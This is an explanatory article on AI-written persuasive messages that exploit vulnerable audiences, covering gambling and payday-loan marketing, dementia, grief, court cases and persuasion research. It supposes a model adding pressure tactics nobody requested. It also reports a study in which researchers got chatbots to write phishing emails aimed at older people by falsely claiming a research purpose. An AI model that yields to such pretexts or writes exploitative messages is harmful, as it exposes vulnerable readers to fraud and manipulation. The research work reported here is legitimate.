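# AI-written persuasive messages that exploit vulnerable audiences

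## The requester, the model and the audience

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text on request. Businesses, charities, political campaigns and individuals use them to write advertisements, fundraising appeals, sales emails and text messages, which they then send to other people. Most of this work is ordinary, but some of the messages go to people who are addicted, grieving, in debt, losing their memory or very young, and a writer can design a message to exploit that vulnerability. Copywriters have done this for as long as advertising has existed. When a model writes the messages instead, its developer has to decide in advance which ones it should write, and for whom.

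### Three parties

The *requester* is the person or business that asks the model to write the message. The *audience* is the people the requester hopes to persuade. They usually take no part in the conversation with the model and don't know it happened.

*AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), by the communication researchers Hancock, Naaman and Levy, gave this arrangement its name and defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent "operates on behalf of a communicator" by altering, extending or producing the messages. They compare it to the relation between a principal and an agent, in which one party delegates some authority to another. The software may only correct the sender's spelling, or it may write the entire message and carry on the exchange with hardly any supervision. One service they describe, Crystal, used a recipient's social media profile to advise senders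 on how that person liked to be addressed. This is an early case of *audience adaptation*, which means changing a message's wording, tone, content or timing to suit the people who will read it. Hancock and colleagues mainly had messages between individuals in mind, so applying their idea to a text sent to four thousand strangers extends it beyond its main use, but they do count a candidate for office whose bot talks to many voters at once.

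Hancock and colleagues note that senders commonly do not disclose the AI's part in a message, and the recipient presumably assumes the sender wrote it. This may affect how people read the message. They cite research on Airbnb host profiles which suggests that when some profiles are written by people and others by machines, readers put less trust in the ones they believe a machine wrote. Readers who do not know that AI was involved have nothing to prompt that distrust, whether or not it is warranted.

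Much of the worry about persuasive AI concerns a simpler situation, in which a chatbot tries to influence the person typing to it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes how people who come to treat a model as a colleague or a romantic partner might start to defer to it. The review also distinguishes misuse, in which somebody deliberately uses the model to do harm, from misalignment, in which the harm arises from what the model has learned to do, without the user intending it. A message written for an audience begins with a requester's purpose, so when it does harm, the case will often be one of misuse. But a well-meaning requester who asks only for "something that gets replies" may receive a message that uses pressure tactics they didn't ask for.

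The chatbot's user can ask a question, object or close the window, but the audience gets a finished text. The model has no contact with the readers, so it cannot detect that one is confused or upset. It has only the *audience description*, meaning whatever the request says about the people to be persuaded and why the requester chose them, just as a copywriter at an agency has only the client's brief. Nobody has asked the readers whether they want to be persuaded. This is true of nearly all advertising and is not wrong in itself, but it means that their agreement cannot serve as a defence if the message harms them.

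The AI developer Anthropic includes a version of this structure in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The document distinguishes "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from people who give it no instructions but whose interests still count. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but will not break the safety codes that protect others.

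The honesty rules that Askell and colleagues set out for Claude don't settle which persuasive messages it may write for others. Those rules cover what Claude asserts in its own voice, so a persuasive essay written at a user's request is not a lie even if Claude disagrees with it. Askell and colleagues treat helping a user influence someone else as a question about harm. They list consent and the vulnerability of the people involved among the relevant considerations, but illustrate both with people who are talking to Claude: a user who wants information that could hurt only that user, and vulnerable people who may be using a consumer app. Neither example applies neatly to an audience outside the conversation. A requester can accept risks to himself but not on behalf of the people on his mailing list.

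### What makes an audience vulnerable

*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reports that vulnerability is commonly defined as a higher risk of harm, a reduced capacity to protect oneself from it, or both. A narrower definition is more useful for persuasive messages. Here, a *vulnerability* is a condition or circumstance that makes a person less able than usual to judge an offer, resist it or bear its consequences. A person may lack only one of these abilities. Someone with early dementia may misjudge what a contract commits them to. A compulsive gambler may understand the odds and bet anyway. A tenant with no savings may judge offers well but be unable to absorb the loss from one mistake.

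In a sense everyone is vulnerable, because everyone has a body that can fail and depends on other people. That sense is too broad to single anyone out, so Rogers and colleagues focus on people who are "more than ordinarily vulnerable". They draw on the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who held that vulnerability is a relation: a person is vulnerable to particular others with respect to particular threats. A man in debt, for example, is vulnerable to a lender in a way that he is not to a furniture seller.

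They then divide vulnerability by its source, into kinds that they call different but overlapping.

Everyone has some *inherent* vulnerability because people have bodies and needs, depend on others, and are emotional and social by nature. Its extent varies with age, health, disability, resilience and the support a person has.

*Situational* vulnerability comes from personal, social, political, economic or environmental circumstances. The paper's example is a family flooded out of its home. In a rich country, with insurance and government help, the family is vulnerable for some weeks, but in a poor country without either, the same flood may leave it vulnerable more or less permanently.

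*Pathogenic* vulnerability arises when the response to a person's vulnerability, or a relationship or institution the person depends on, makes matters worse. For example, people with cognitive disabilities need carers, who may abuse them. Official protection can also cause it. Rogers and colleagues argue that the Australian government's emergency intervention in the Northern Territory, ostensibly a response to child sexual abuse in Aboriginal communities, created new pathogenic vulnerabilities. In their account, pathogenic vulnerability is distinctive because it undermines people's agency or deepens their sense of powerlessness.

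Rogers and colleagues built this scheme for health ethics, so placing the readers of sales messages in it takes some judgement. Youth is the clearest case of inherent vulnerability, and the only one that reliably ends with time. Cognitive decline is also inherent, but living alone adds a situational layer, and a relative who controls the bank account and steals from it adds a pathogenic one. Grief is both inherent and situational, because the capacity for it is part of our social nature and the loss is an event. Debt starts as situational and becomes pathogenic when the creditor's fees and renewals keep the borrower from getting out. Addiction is the hardest to place. It is a health condition that hard circumstances can aggravate, and when the company that profits from the habit also sends the messages that sustain it, the relationship is pathogenic.

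The pathogenic category is especially relevant to persuasion because a message can itself help make the reader worse off. An advertiser is producing vulnerability if its product or pressure deepens people's difficulties and it then writes to them again, but not if it finds people already in difficulty and sells them something harmless.

None of these states is a fixed property of a type of person. The bioethicist Florencia Luna, whose view *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* summarises, looks at the circumstances that make someone vulnerable and rejects the idea of vulnerability as a permanent category. Rogers and colleagues similarly distinguish being disposed to a vulnerability from actually undergoing it. Anyone who loves somebody is disposed to grief, for example, but undergoes it only after a loss. The states can also occur together. A widower with a failing memory may discover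 that his wife left debts, and his grief, memory loss and debts each make the others harder to manage.

People within any group differ widely. Some people in their eighties read contracts more carefully than their grandchildren do, and some people in debt are keeping to a repayment plan. Rogers and colleagues relay a long-running complaint that research rules labelling entire groups as vulnerable stereotype their members as unable to look after themselves and invite unjustified paternalism. Committees that kept pregnant women, children, older people and the mentally ill out of medical trials also left doctors knowing less about how to treat them. Much the same applies to AI. A model that declined to write anything addressed to old or indebted people would protect them from some bad offers, but it would also deprive them of messages about hearing-aid discounts and advice lines.

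### Deception, manipulation and exploitation

A message can be dishonest, manipulative or exploitative without being the other two, though people who object to a predatory message tend to call it all three.

*Deception* means causing someone to hold a false belief, whether by a false statement or a misleading true one. If a buyer asks about the mechanical history of a car with engine trouble, and the seller replies that it started beautifully in the frost yesterday, the seller deceives the buyer without saying anything false. Askell and colleagues also count technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implication as ways of creating a false impression.

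*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's judgement, with or without false statements. Definitions differ on whether it must be covert. Jones and Bergen treat it as covert influence that exploits weak points in someone's decision-making without their seeing how, and deception as the kind that does so through false beliefs. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on reasons and evidence that the other person can inspect, but concede that there may often be no clear line between the two, for instance when an advocate uses only the facts that suit the case. Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency by illegitimate means, whether or not it is concealed. This broader definition suits vulnerable audiences better. A man trying to stop gambling may see exactly how a free-bet offer is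 meant to influence him, resent it, and still place the bet, and his noticing would be an odd reason to say he was not manipulated.

*Exploitation* means using a person's vulnerability to get something from them in a way that wrongs or harms them. Goodin's shorter definition, as Rogers and colleagues give it, is taking unfair advantage. He thought the opportunity was greatest where one side controls something the other needs and cannot get elsewhere. Philosophers have long disputed what makes an advantage unfair. Jones and Bergen group exploitation with coercion, as a more direct form of influence than persuasion. That is reasonable for classifying techniques, but it leaves out the case that matters most here, in which somebody exploits a reader by persuading them. Exploitation describes what the sender takes, from whom, and on what terms, while deception and manipulation describe how the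 influence works.

Suppose that a firm selling memorial stones obtains a list of recent deaths and writes to a widow nine days after the funeral. The letter includes the full price, an accurate description of the granite, instructions for cancelling and a note that other masons charge less for similar work. Everything in it is true, and it leaves her with no false beliefs about the stone or its price. But the firm chose the ninth day because its sales records show that people rarely call a second mason so soon after being widowed, and it charges them twice what it charges customers who come in a year later. The widow cannot face calling other masons, so she pays the firm's price.

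Nobody has deceived her. Whether the firm has manipulated her is arguable, since the letter contains no deadline or appeal to guilt; if anything bypasses her judgement, it is the letter's timing. But the firm has exploited her by using her grief to collect double the money. Checking the letter's facts would not have revealed this, because the wrong was in the choice of reader, day and price. A model given only the draft and a request to improve the wording would have had almost no evidence of this.

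It is also possible to deceive or manipulate people without exploiting them. Friends who lie to get someone to a surprise party deceive that person but don't exploit them. A dentist who plays on a patient's horror of false teeth until the patient starts to floss has perhaps manipulated him, but has taken nothing from him.

### A lender and a debt charity

The European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities include the example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A *predatory product* here means an offer whose profit depends largely on buyers who misjudge it or cannot afford it. In two invented requests, a language model is asked to write to the same kind of audience.

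A short-term lender asks an AI model to write a text message to tenants who are behind on their rent. The lender wants them to apply for loans to pay their landlords, and it earns its income from the interest and fees they would owe.

A debt charity asks the same model for a text message urging the same tenants to call its free advice line before the landlord takes them to court.

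## How messages exploit gambling addiction and debt

Betting and high-cost lending are legal in many countries, and both businesses earn the most from customers who keep coming back. A bookmaker earns little from someone who bets once a year on a famous horse race. A payday lender, which lends small sums until the borrower's next wage, earns more from a customer who renews a loan five times than from one who repays it on time. A message that brings a struggling customer back can therefore be profitable even if it contains nothing false.

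### Cues, free bets and chasing losses

People who gamble compulsively have usually learned to associate betting with cues, such as the hour before a race or the colours of an app. In *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993), Robinson and Berridge argued that after repeated drug use, cues can make people want the drug intensely even if they no longer enjoy it much. Other researchers have since applied the idea to gambling.

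A text from a betting company can act as a cue to gamble. It arrives on the phone a person uses to bet, often with a link to an account where their bank card is saved, so they may place a bet within a minute of feeling the urge. Someone who decided in the morning not to bet has to decide again when a text arrives shortly before a match.

The systematic review *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet* describes a study in which Australian bettors forwarded the messages they received to researchers. Sports bettors received an average of 3.7 emails and 2.3 texts over a week, and people who bet on horses received nearly twice as many. Emails were associated with stronger intentions to bet, and texts with more money spent. But bookmakers may send the most messages to people who already bet the most, so these associations do not show that the messages caused the betting.

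Many of these messages offer a free bet, so acting on the urge seems to cost nothing. A free bet is usually worth less than its face value because the bookmaker pays out the winnings but not the stake. At even odds, a winning £10 bet returns £20, while a winning £10 free bet returns £10. The free bet is therefore worth about £5 at fair odds, and less after the bookmaker's margin. On a fair nine-to-one outsider, the same free bet is worth £9, so the offer also encourages people to bet on long shots. Customers often have to deposit money or place an ordinary bet to qualify. Once the free bet has lost, the app is already open and the account has money in it. According to the NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm*, bonus bets and matched deposits, in which the company adds to what the customer pays in, carried the greatest risk of harm among direct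 offers.

Messages can also exploit a gambler's recent losses. Kahneman and Tversky observed in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people who have not come to terms with a loss will take gambles they would otherwise refuse. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists returning another day to get even as a sign of gambling disorder. A betting company knows to the minute when a customer has lost. If it sends a message that evening implying that the money can still be won back, the next bet looks like a way to undo the loss.

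A gambler who bets again to win back a loss has no better odds than before. Suppose he has lost £200 and stakes another £200 on an even-money bet with a 5 percent bookmaker's margin. He has a 47.5 percent chance of breaking even and a 52.5 percent chance of being £400 down, with a stronger reason to chase his losses than before. Bookmakers have records that would show how often they time messages to follow a loss, but they rarely publish them.

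Gambling companies have a reason to want the heaviest gamblers back. A House of Lords committee estimated in *Gambling Harm – Time for Action* (2020) that 60 percent of the British industry's profits came from the roughly 5 percent of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. The exact share is uncertain because such estimates depend partly on what people tell surveys about their own gambling. Affiliates, the outside firms that bookmakers pay to send them customers, also have an incentive to target people likely to lose heavily, according to the NSW Government's summary.

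### The Australian opt-out trial

*Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian trial that tested whether bookmakers' marketing messages cause betting. During the 2023 winter sports season, the trial stopped the messages for some bettors and not others. The researchers recruited regular sports and race bettors through online survey panels and accepted only those who said they were willing to opt out of the messages. About half of the final sample scored in the moderate-risk or problem range on a standard gambling questionnaire.

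The researchers then randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group. The treatment group had to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and phone calls from every bookmaker they had an account with, and send in proof, such as screenshots. The control group kept receiving marketing as usual. For two weeks, both groups filled in a survey every 48 hours about their bets, their spending and ten possible short-term harms, such as feeling distressed about betting. The analysis covered 227 people, 96 who had opted out and 131 who had not.

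| Average per person | Kept receiving messages | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Money bet over two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

Both groups bet most at weekends, when the big fixtures took place. Opting out seems to have reduced betting at these peaks without changing when they occurred. Rockloff and colleagues conclude that direct marketing intensifies betting among a company's existing customers, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's description of its marketing as competition for customers.

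The results first appeared in a government-funded report, *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024). In its summary, the NSW Government misstates them as shares of people ("23% of people placing fewer bets"), but the 23% is the difference between the two groups' averages.

A serious weakness of the trial is that its analysis leaves out 151 people whom the researchers told to opt out but who never sent the required proof, more than it kept in that group. Those who tracked down every bookmaker they had an account with and photographed each confirmation may have been better organised or keener to cut down than those who didn't. The control group did not have to do this. The two groups were similar in age, sex and gambling severity, but those measures would not reveal a difference in motivation.

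The researchers had also not registered their analysis in advance, and participants reported their own bets and losses. Being asked to opt out may itself have prompted some people to take a break. However, people who opted out probably still saw some gambling advertising, which would make the measured effect too small. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the fortnight, but the gaps in spending and harm did not clearly narrow. It is believable that the messages increase betting, because the result fits the earlier correlations well, but the size of the effect, especially the 67 percent figure, is much less certain.

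### RTM v Bonne Terre

In England, a man who describes himself as a recovering online gambling addict sued Bonne Terre, one of the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming, over its use of his data and its marketing to him in 2017 and 2018. The Guardian reported that the company sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails offering free bets and prizes in those two years, or nearly two a day. The man, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, lost more than £45,000 with Sky Betting and Gaming over almost ten years, according to his lawyer, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025).

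Computer Weekly's *High Court* quotes the trial judge's findings on what the company knew about RTM. Its models rated him a "high-value" customer, and it marketed to him accordingly. Its system for suppressing marketing to people at risk never flagged him. The financial triggers were set too high for a man of his modest means to realistically reach, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of the customers its marketing team found most attractive might also be the ones most at risk of harm. A marketing request for an email to "high-value customers" would have included RTM, and the writer, human or machine, could not have known from that phrase that he was an addict.

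The case depended on whether RTM had given valid consent. UK data protection law required the company to have his agreement before it placed tracking cookies on his devices or sent him marketing, and he had clicked through the notices. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) explains that Mrs Justice Collins Rice divided valid consent into three strands: the person's actual state of mind, the autonomy of the decision, and the company's ability to prove that he agreed. In January 2025 she held that RTM's consent was not valid, because he had clicked without thinking about what he was agreeing to and his gambling had impaired his autonomy "to a real degree".

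In the judge's view, the gambler's agreement to receive the emails wasn't free enough, because it came directly from his damaged autonomy. She did not find that he lacked the legal capacity to agree, or that the emails were unwelcome. He had wanted them, and *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers and sets limits* (Lopez, 2026) quotes the judgment's phrase that he "perhaps craved" them. Her reasoning is close to Robinson and Berridge's account of craving, in which wanting something is poor evidence that it does a person any good.

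The company appealed, and in April 2026 it won. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), three Court of Appeal judges held that consent is objective. It depends on what a person does, such as ticking a box, and on whether the company asked clearly and left a free choice, not on the person's state of mind. Lopez, who writes for the gambling trade, describes the practical worry behind the ruling. Under the first judge's test, no company could be sure of its customers' consent, since any of them might have a vulnerability it knew nothing about. Sellers of alcohol and others whose customers include addicts would face the same problem. The appeal court also held that the first judge had decided the case on an argument RTM had not made. It said she was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send him personalised marketing, so that part of his account is no longer a finding of fact.

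The Court of Appeal sent the rest of the case back for trial before a different judge. RTM still claims that the company processed his data unfairly, which the company denies. In non-binding remarks, Lord Justice Warby suggested that marketing might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that the customer's ability to choose was compromised. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns businesses that failing to act on signs of vulnerability in their records could therefore cause them trouble. The appeal ruling makes sense as a rule about permission, because a company can check whether a customer ticked a box but not why. But valid permission to send emails is weak evidence that a particular email does not exploit its reader.

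### How a loan pitch works on someone short of money

Debt affects judgement differently from addiction, mainly by taking up attention. In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir had people play games in which some players had plenty of guesses or time and others had very little. In some versions, players could borrow from later rounds at interest. Players with little concentrated hard on the current round, borrowed heavily, and finished with lower scores than similar players who could not borrow. The psychologists argue that scarcity draws attention to the pressing need and away from everything else, including the consequences of borrowing to meet it.

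When Shah and colleagues repeated their experiments in 2019, the borrowing result held up, but an effect of scarcity on mental fatigue did not. Carvalho, Meier and Wang, in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), tested low-income Americans shortly before and after payday. The groups did equally well on tests of thinking, although people still waiting for their pay were more impatient about money. The evidence therefore gives fair support to the idea that people short of cash focus on today's bill and neglect next month's, but less to the idea that lack of money makes them think badly in general.

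A loan message to tenants behind on their rent can use this narrowing without saying anything false. It mentions the rent and promises the money by tomorrow, addressing the one problem the reader is already thinking about. Then it gives the price as a monthly payment, which the reader can compare with her wages.

A lender can lower the monthly payment on a loan by lengthening the term, which raises the total cost. At 3 percent interest a month, a £1,000 loan repaid over one year costs about £100 a month and £1,205 in total. Over three years, the payment falls to about £46 a month, but the total rises to £1,649 and the interest more than triples. Stango and Zinman, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), found that people tend to underestimate a loan's interest rate when they are shown its size and repayments.

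Payday loans usually have no monthly instalments, but their fees also hide the total cost. The lender charges a fee for two weeks, which looks small beside the rent. If the borrower cannot repay the whole sum when her wages arrive, she pays the fee again to renew the loan and still owes everything she borrowed. The total cost depends on how many times she renews, which an advertisement that gives only the fee leaves out. A borrower who believes that an offer ends tonight also has a reason to accept it without comparing lenders or calling an advice line.

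### Testing loan letters and payday envelopes

In *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010), the economists Bertrand, Karlan, Mullainathan, Shafir and Zinman measured how much the design of a loan letter matters. A South African consumer lender mailed offers to about 53,000 former customers, randomly varying the interest rate, the application deadline and features of the letter unrelated to price. Because the rate varied too, the researchers could express the effect of a photograph or a table as an equivalent change in the interest rate.

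More people took a loan when the letter showed fewer example loans, did not suggest a use for the money, or carried a photograph of an attractive woman. Each of these features raised demand about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter, for instance from 8 percent a month to 6.

The result does not show that the letters harmed anyone. Fewer examples may just have made the letter easier to read. It is harder to argue that the photograph helped borrowers decide, because it has no bearing on the loan's cost or their ability to repay it. The researchers also concluded that the content worked mainly through intuition rather than reasoning.

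The researchers also found that short deadlines did not increase borrowing, and that people borrowed more when they had longer to apply. This counts against the simplest claims for urgency, though a deadline some weeks off in a letter differs from a text saying that an offer ends tonight. They found it difficult to predict which features would work, so a lender who wants the effective ones has to try many versions, which a language model can write cheaply.

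Bertrand and Morse, in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), tried the opposite approach by making the cost easier to see. They worked with a US payday lending chain that gave some borrowers their cash in envelopes printed with information. One version showed how the fees on a $300 loan add up, from $45 for two weeks to $270 if the borrower kept renewing for three months, alongside the much smaller interest on the same sum borrowed on a credit card. Other versions compared annual percentage rates or showed how often typical borrowers renew.

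Envelopes that showed the total fees in dollars reduced borrowing by about 11 percent over the following four months. The other versions had weaker or less certain effects. The borrowers who saw the envelopes were already customers and knew the fee for two weeks, but some evidently didn't know how much the fees added up to over several months. This fits the idea that they had been considering one payday at a time. Leaving the total out of an advertisement therefore probably has some effect on who borrows.

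### Customers who want the offer

One objection is that many people want these offers and understand them. Some bettors look for free bets and use them carefully, and Rockloff and colleagues allow for them by suggesting limits on marketing rather than a complete ban. Someone who needs to fix a car to get to work may reasonably take out an expensive loan to get the money quickly. Karlan and Zinman tested this in *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), also in South Africa, by having a lender randomly approve some applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected, for loans that cost about 200 percent a year. Some months later, the applicants who got the loans were on the whole better off, with more of them in work and fewer going hungry, although they also reported more stress.

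In November 2026 the High Court in England also stressed personal autonomy when it dismissed a negligence claim over a gambler's death, according to *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care* (Andrews, 2026). The note comes from the chambers of two of the operator's barristers.

The research only partly distinguishes willing customers from exploited ones. The systematic review *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* reports that people harmed by gambling are more likely than others to say that direct marketing led them to spend money they had not planned to, but this difference is based on self-reports. The opt-out trial reports combined effects for all participants, so it cannot show whether recreational bettors lost anything by opting out or whether people with a gambling problem received nearly all the benefit.

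The loan experiments have a similar gap. People who borrowed because of a photograph were probably not choosing on price, but nobody can tell which borrowers they were. In the payday study, most borrowing continued after people were shown the fees. Some of those borrowers will have understood the cost and accepted it. Others may not have read the envelope or had any other way to get the money.

Payday borrowers who correctly expect to borrow again may still not welcome an offer of another loan. Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman, in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), asked customers of a large payday lender how likely they were to borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated the likelihood, but the rest were right on average, which surprised the experts whom the researchers had polled beforehand. Yet borrowers were willing to give up money for an incentive to stay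 out of debt. A message designed to bring them back sooner would work against their wish to stay out of debt, and many of them would learn nothing new from seeing the total cost in it.

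## How messages exploit cognitive decline, grief and youth

Many gamblers and payday borrowers understand an offer but struggle to resist or afford it. Someone with early dementia, a recent widower or a six-year-old may misjudge the offer itself. Clearer prices and disclaimers may help these people less, because acting on a disclaimer takes the judgement they lack.

### Remembering, doubting and spotting a liar

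Turning down a bad offer takes several abilities, and a person can lose one while keeping the others.

People check messages against what they remember. A man who knows he never had a boiler warranty will throw away a letter thanking him for agreeing to renew it. A man who has grown used to forgetting things may assume he forgot this too, and pay. A donor who doesn't remember last week's gift may answer the same appeal again. Even an honest charity can drain that donor's savings if it writes most often to whoever responds most often.

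Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, may also help a reader notice that the parts of a message don't fit together. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless imitations of phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information. They sent two a day for 30 days to 182 adults aged 18 to 90, who did not know the emails were part of the study. Older people were more likely to fall for them. TheSIMULATED combination of older age and poor working memory increased this risk only in people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The study had only 46 carriers of the variant, and the combined effect was only narrowly statistically significant, so the genetic result needs repeating.

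People can also understand and remember a claim without doubting it. In *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012) tested 18 patients with damage to one part of the brain's frontal lobes, using eight advertisements that the US Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading. The patients believed the advertisements more, and were more willing to buy the products, than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. *Benefit of the doubt*, by the same researchers, explains that this held even when a disclaimer contradicted the misleading claim, and that differences in memory, intelligence or reading ability did not account for it. The result shows that a disclaimer can fail with someone who reads it well, but it may not carry over to dementia because these patients had localised brain injuries.

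Ageing may also make people less able to sense whom to distrust. In *Age-Related Differences in Amygdala Activation Associated With Face Trustworthiness*, older and younger adults gave different ratings to faces that looked ambiguously untrustworthy, which fits other evidence that older people respond less to signs of untrustworthiness. People reading a letter or text message can't see the sender's face, so they have to judge the wording, layout and sender's name, all of which a fraudster can choose.

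One mail-order fraud shows how a sender can exploit people who have already responded once. In 2024 a US court sentenced Patrice Runner to ten years in prison for a scheme that took more than $175 million from over 1.3 million Americans, many of them elderly. According to the US Department of Justice, he sent mass-produced letters disguised as personal messages from psychics, and anyone who paid once received dozens more letters. People who had forgotten the first payment, or that nothing came of it, would have been especially vulnerable to the later letters.

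### Losses before a diagnosis

Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, linked the credit files and medical claims of 81,364 older Americans who lived alone, so that no spouse could take over the bills. Six years before diagnosis, people who later developed dementia were already slightly more likely than similar people to have missed a payment (7.7 percent compared with 7.3 percent). Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9 and 6.9 percent. They found no such pattern before a diagnosis of arthritis, glaucoma or a hip fracture.

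Missed payments show that the ability to manage money can start to fail years before a diagnosis. They are evidence of forgetting, though, not of anyone's sales tactics, and a gap of four people in a thousand is too small to identify anybody. People with cognitive impairment often overestimate their abilities, as Nicholas and colleagues explain, and their families and doctors may notice the problem late. In earlier research on couples, 80 percent of those in charge of the money kept that role after a decline consistent with dementia. A customer's file that doesn't mention dementia is therefore weak evidence that the customer can judge an offer.

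Wariness of scams may also fade before dementia develops. The neuropsychologist Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago gave 935 older people without dementia a short questionnaire about scams, then tested their thinking every year. Rush University's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia* describes the results, published in 2019. Over about six years, 152 people developed Alzheimer's dementia, and those with low scam awareness had twice the risk of those with high awareness. Among the 264 who died, low awareness was associated with more Alzheimer's changes in the brain.

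The questionnaire asks people whether they answer calls from unknown numbers, whether they stay on the line with telemarketers, and whether they know that fraudsters often target people over 65. Boyle, Wang and colleagues reported a follow-up with 1,092 people from the same long-running cohort in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*. They estimated that highly susceptible people developed dementia at 90.9 years on average, compared with 98.2 for the least susceptible. The gap was nearly as wide among the 770 people who had no cognitive impairment at the start, and it remained after the researchers accounted for loneliness and income, which might have explained why some people stay on the phone.

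Boyle and colleagues think that early disease impairs judgement before ordinary tests can detect anything, which is plausible and supported by the autopsies. But the second study does not independently confirm the first, since it drew on the same cohort, whose members are mostly white and well educated. The 2019 study also left out more than half of the people initially eligible, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia*. The link is also a poor predictor for any one person. Boyle told the Associated Press (2019) that older people who start making such mistakes will not necessarily develop dementia.

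*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to a scam by inventing a government agency. The researchers wrote to 644 members of the Rush cohort, whose average age was nearly 86, about suspicious activity on their benefits file, then phoned them. Most never answered. Of the 203 who spoke to the supposed official, 97 were sceptical and 106 went along, and most of the 106 gave away personal information. Four percent of the sceptics had dementia, compared with 14 percent of those who went along. But 91 of the 106 did not have dementia, so a rule that protected only people with a diagnosis would have missed most of those who went along.

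### AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested whether older people would click on phishing emails written by AI models. They got chatbots to write the emails through workarounds such as falsely claiming a research purpose. With Reuters journalists, they then recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Reuters reported that they used nine emails in all. Each volunteer received one to three. One of the emails offered a free coffee at a charity event.

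Twelve of the 108 volunteers, or 11 percent, clicked a link. About 4.5 percent of the 268 emails led to a click. The link opened a page explaining the study. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had stopped the payment.

The trial shows that AI-written emails can get some older people to click. It cannot show that AI made the emails more effective, because no participant received a phishing email written by a person. It also had no younger participants, so it cannot show that older people are easier to fool. Heiding and Lermen call everyone who clicked "compromised", but someone who clicks on an offer of free coffee might not hand over money.

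Allowing for chance, the true rate among similar volunteers could be anywhere from roughly 6 to 18 percent. Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The Rush experiment can't supply the missing comparison. Only 8 of the 223 people whom Yu and colleagues emailed clicked the link, but those people were probably older and received a warning about their benefits instead of an invitation, so the difference in click rates can't be attributed to who or what wrote the emails.

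The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 201,266 complaints of internet crime from people aged 60 and over, with losses of $7.748 billion. Their complaints rose by 37 percent in a year and their losses by 59 percent. The average loss was about $38,500, and the largest losses came from fake investments, at $3.5 billion. Only 3,143 of the complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $352 million, but victims often cannot tell whether a fraudster used it. The totals cover everything from romance scams to stolen data, so they do not show how much persuasive messages contributed. They also do not show how many victims had cognitive decline.

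### Grief

Grief does not usually make people bad at reasoning. Saavedra Pérez, Ikram and colleagues compared bereaved and other older people in the Netherlands in *Cognition, Structural Brain Changes and Complicated Grief* (2015). People whose grief was unusually severe and long-lasting did slightly worse on some tests of thinking, but people with ordinary grief did as well as those who were not grieving. A mourner who can follow an argument may still have little attention to spare for a contract. Participants also took the tests in a research centre, not at home in the week of a funeral.

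Grief reliably brings longing. Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues followed 233 bereaved people for *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief* (2007) and found that, over the first two years, yearning for the dead person was stronger than disbelief, anger or depression. When the Welsh doctor Dewi Rees interviewed nearly 300 widowed people for *The Hallucinations of Widowhood* (1971), almost half said they had seen, heard or felt the presence of their dead husband or wife. This is normal and often comforting for most mourners, but it also means that an offer of contact with the dead appeals to a wish they already have.

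A death also leaves the survivor with decisions they may never have made before. A widow whose husband managed their investments may receive his life insurance as a lump sum while she is arranging his funeral, dealing with his bank and finding out what he owed. Gentry, Kennedy and colleagues described this problem in *The Vulnerability of Those Grieving the Death of a Loved One* (1995), drawing on interviews with bereaved people. A financial adviser who writes to her that month may be offering real help or a bad annuity, and she has little experience to help her judge which.

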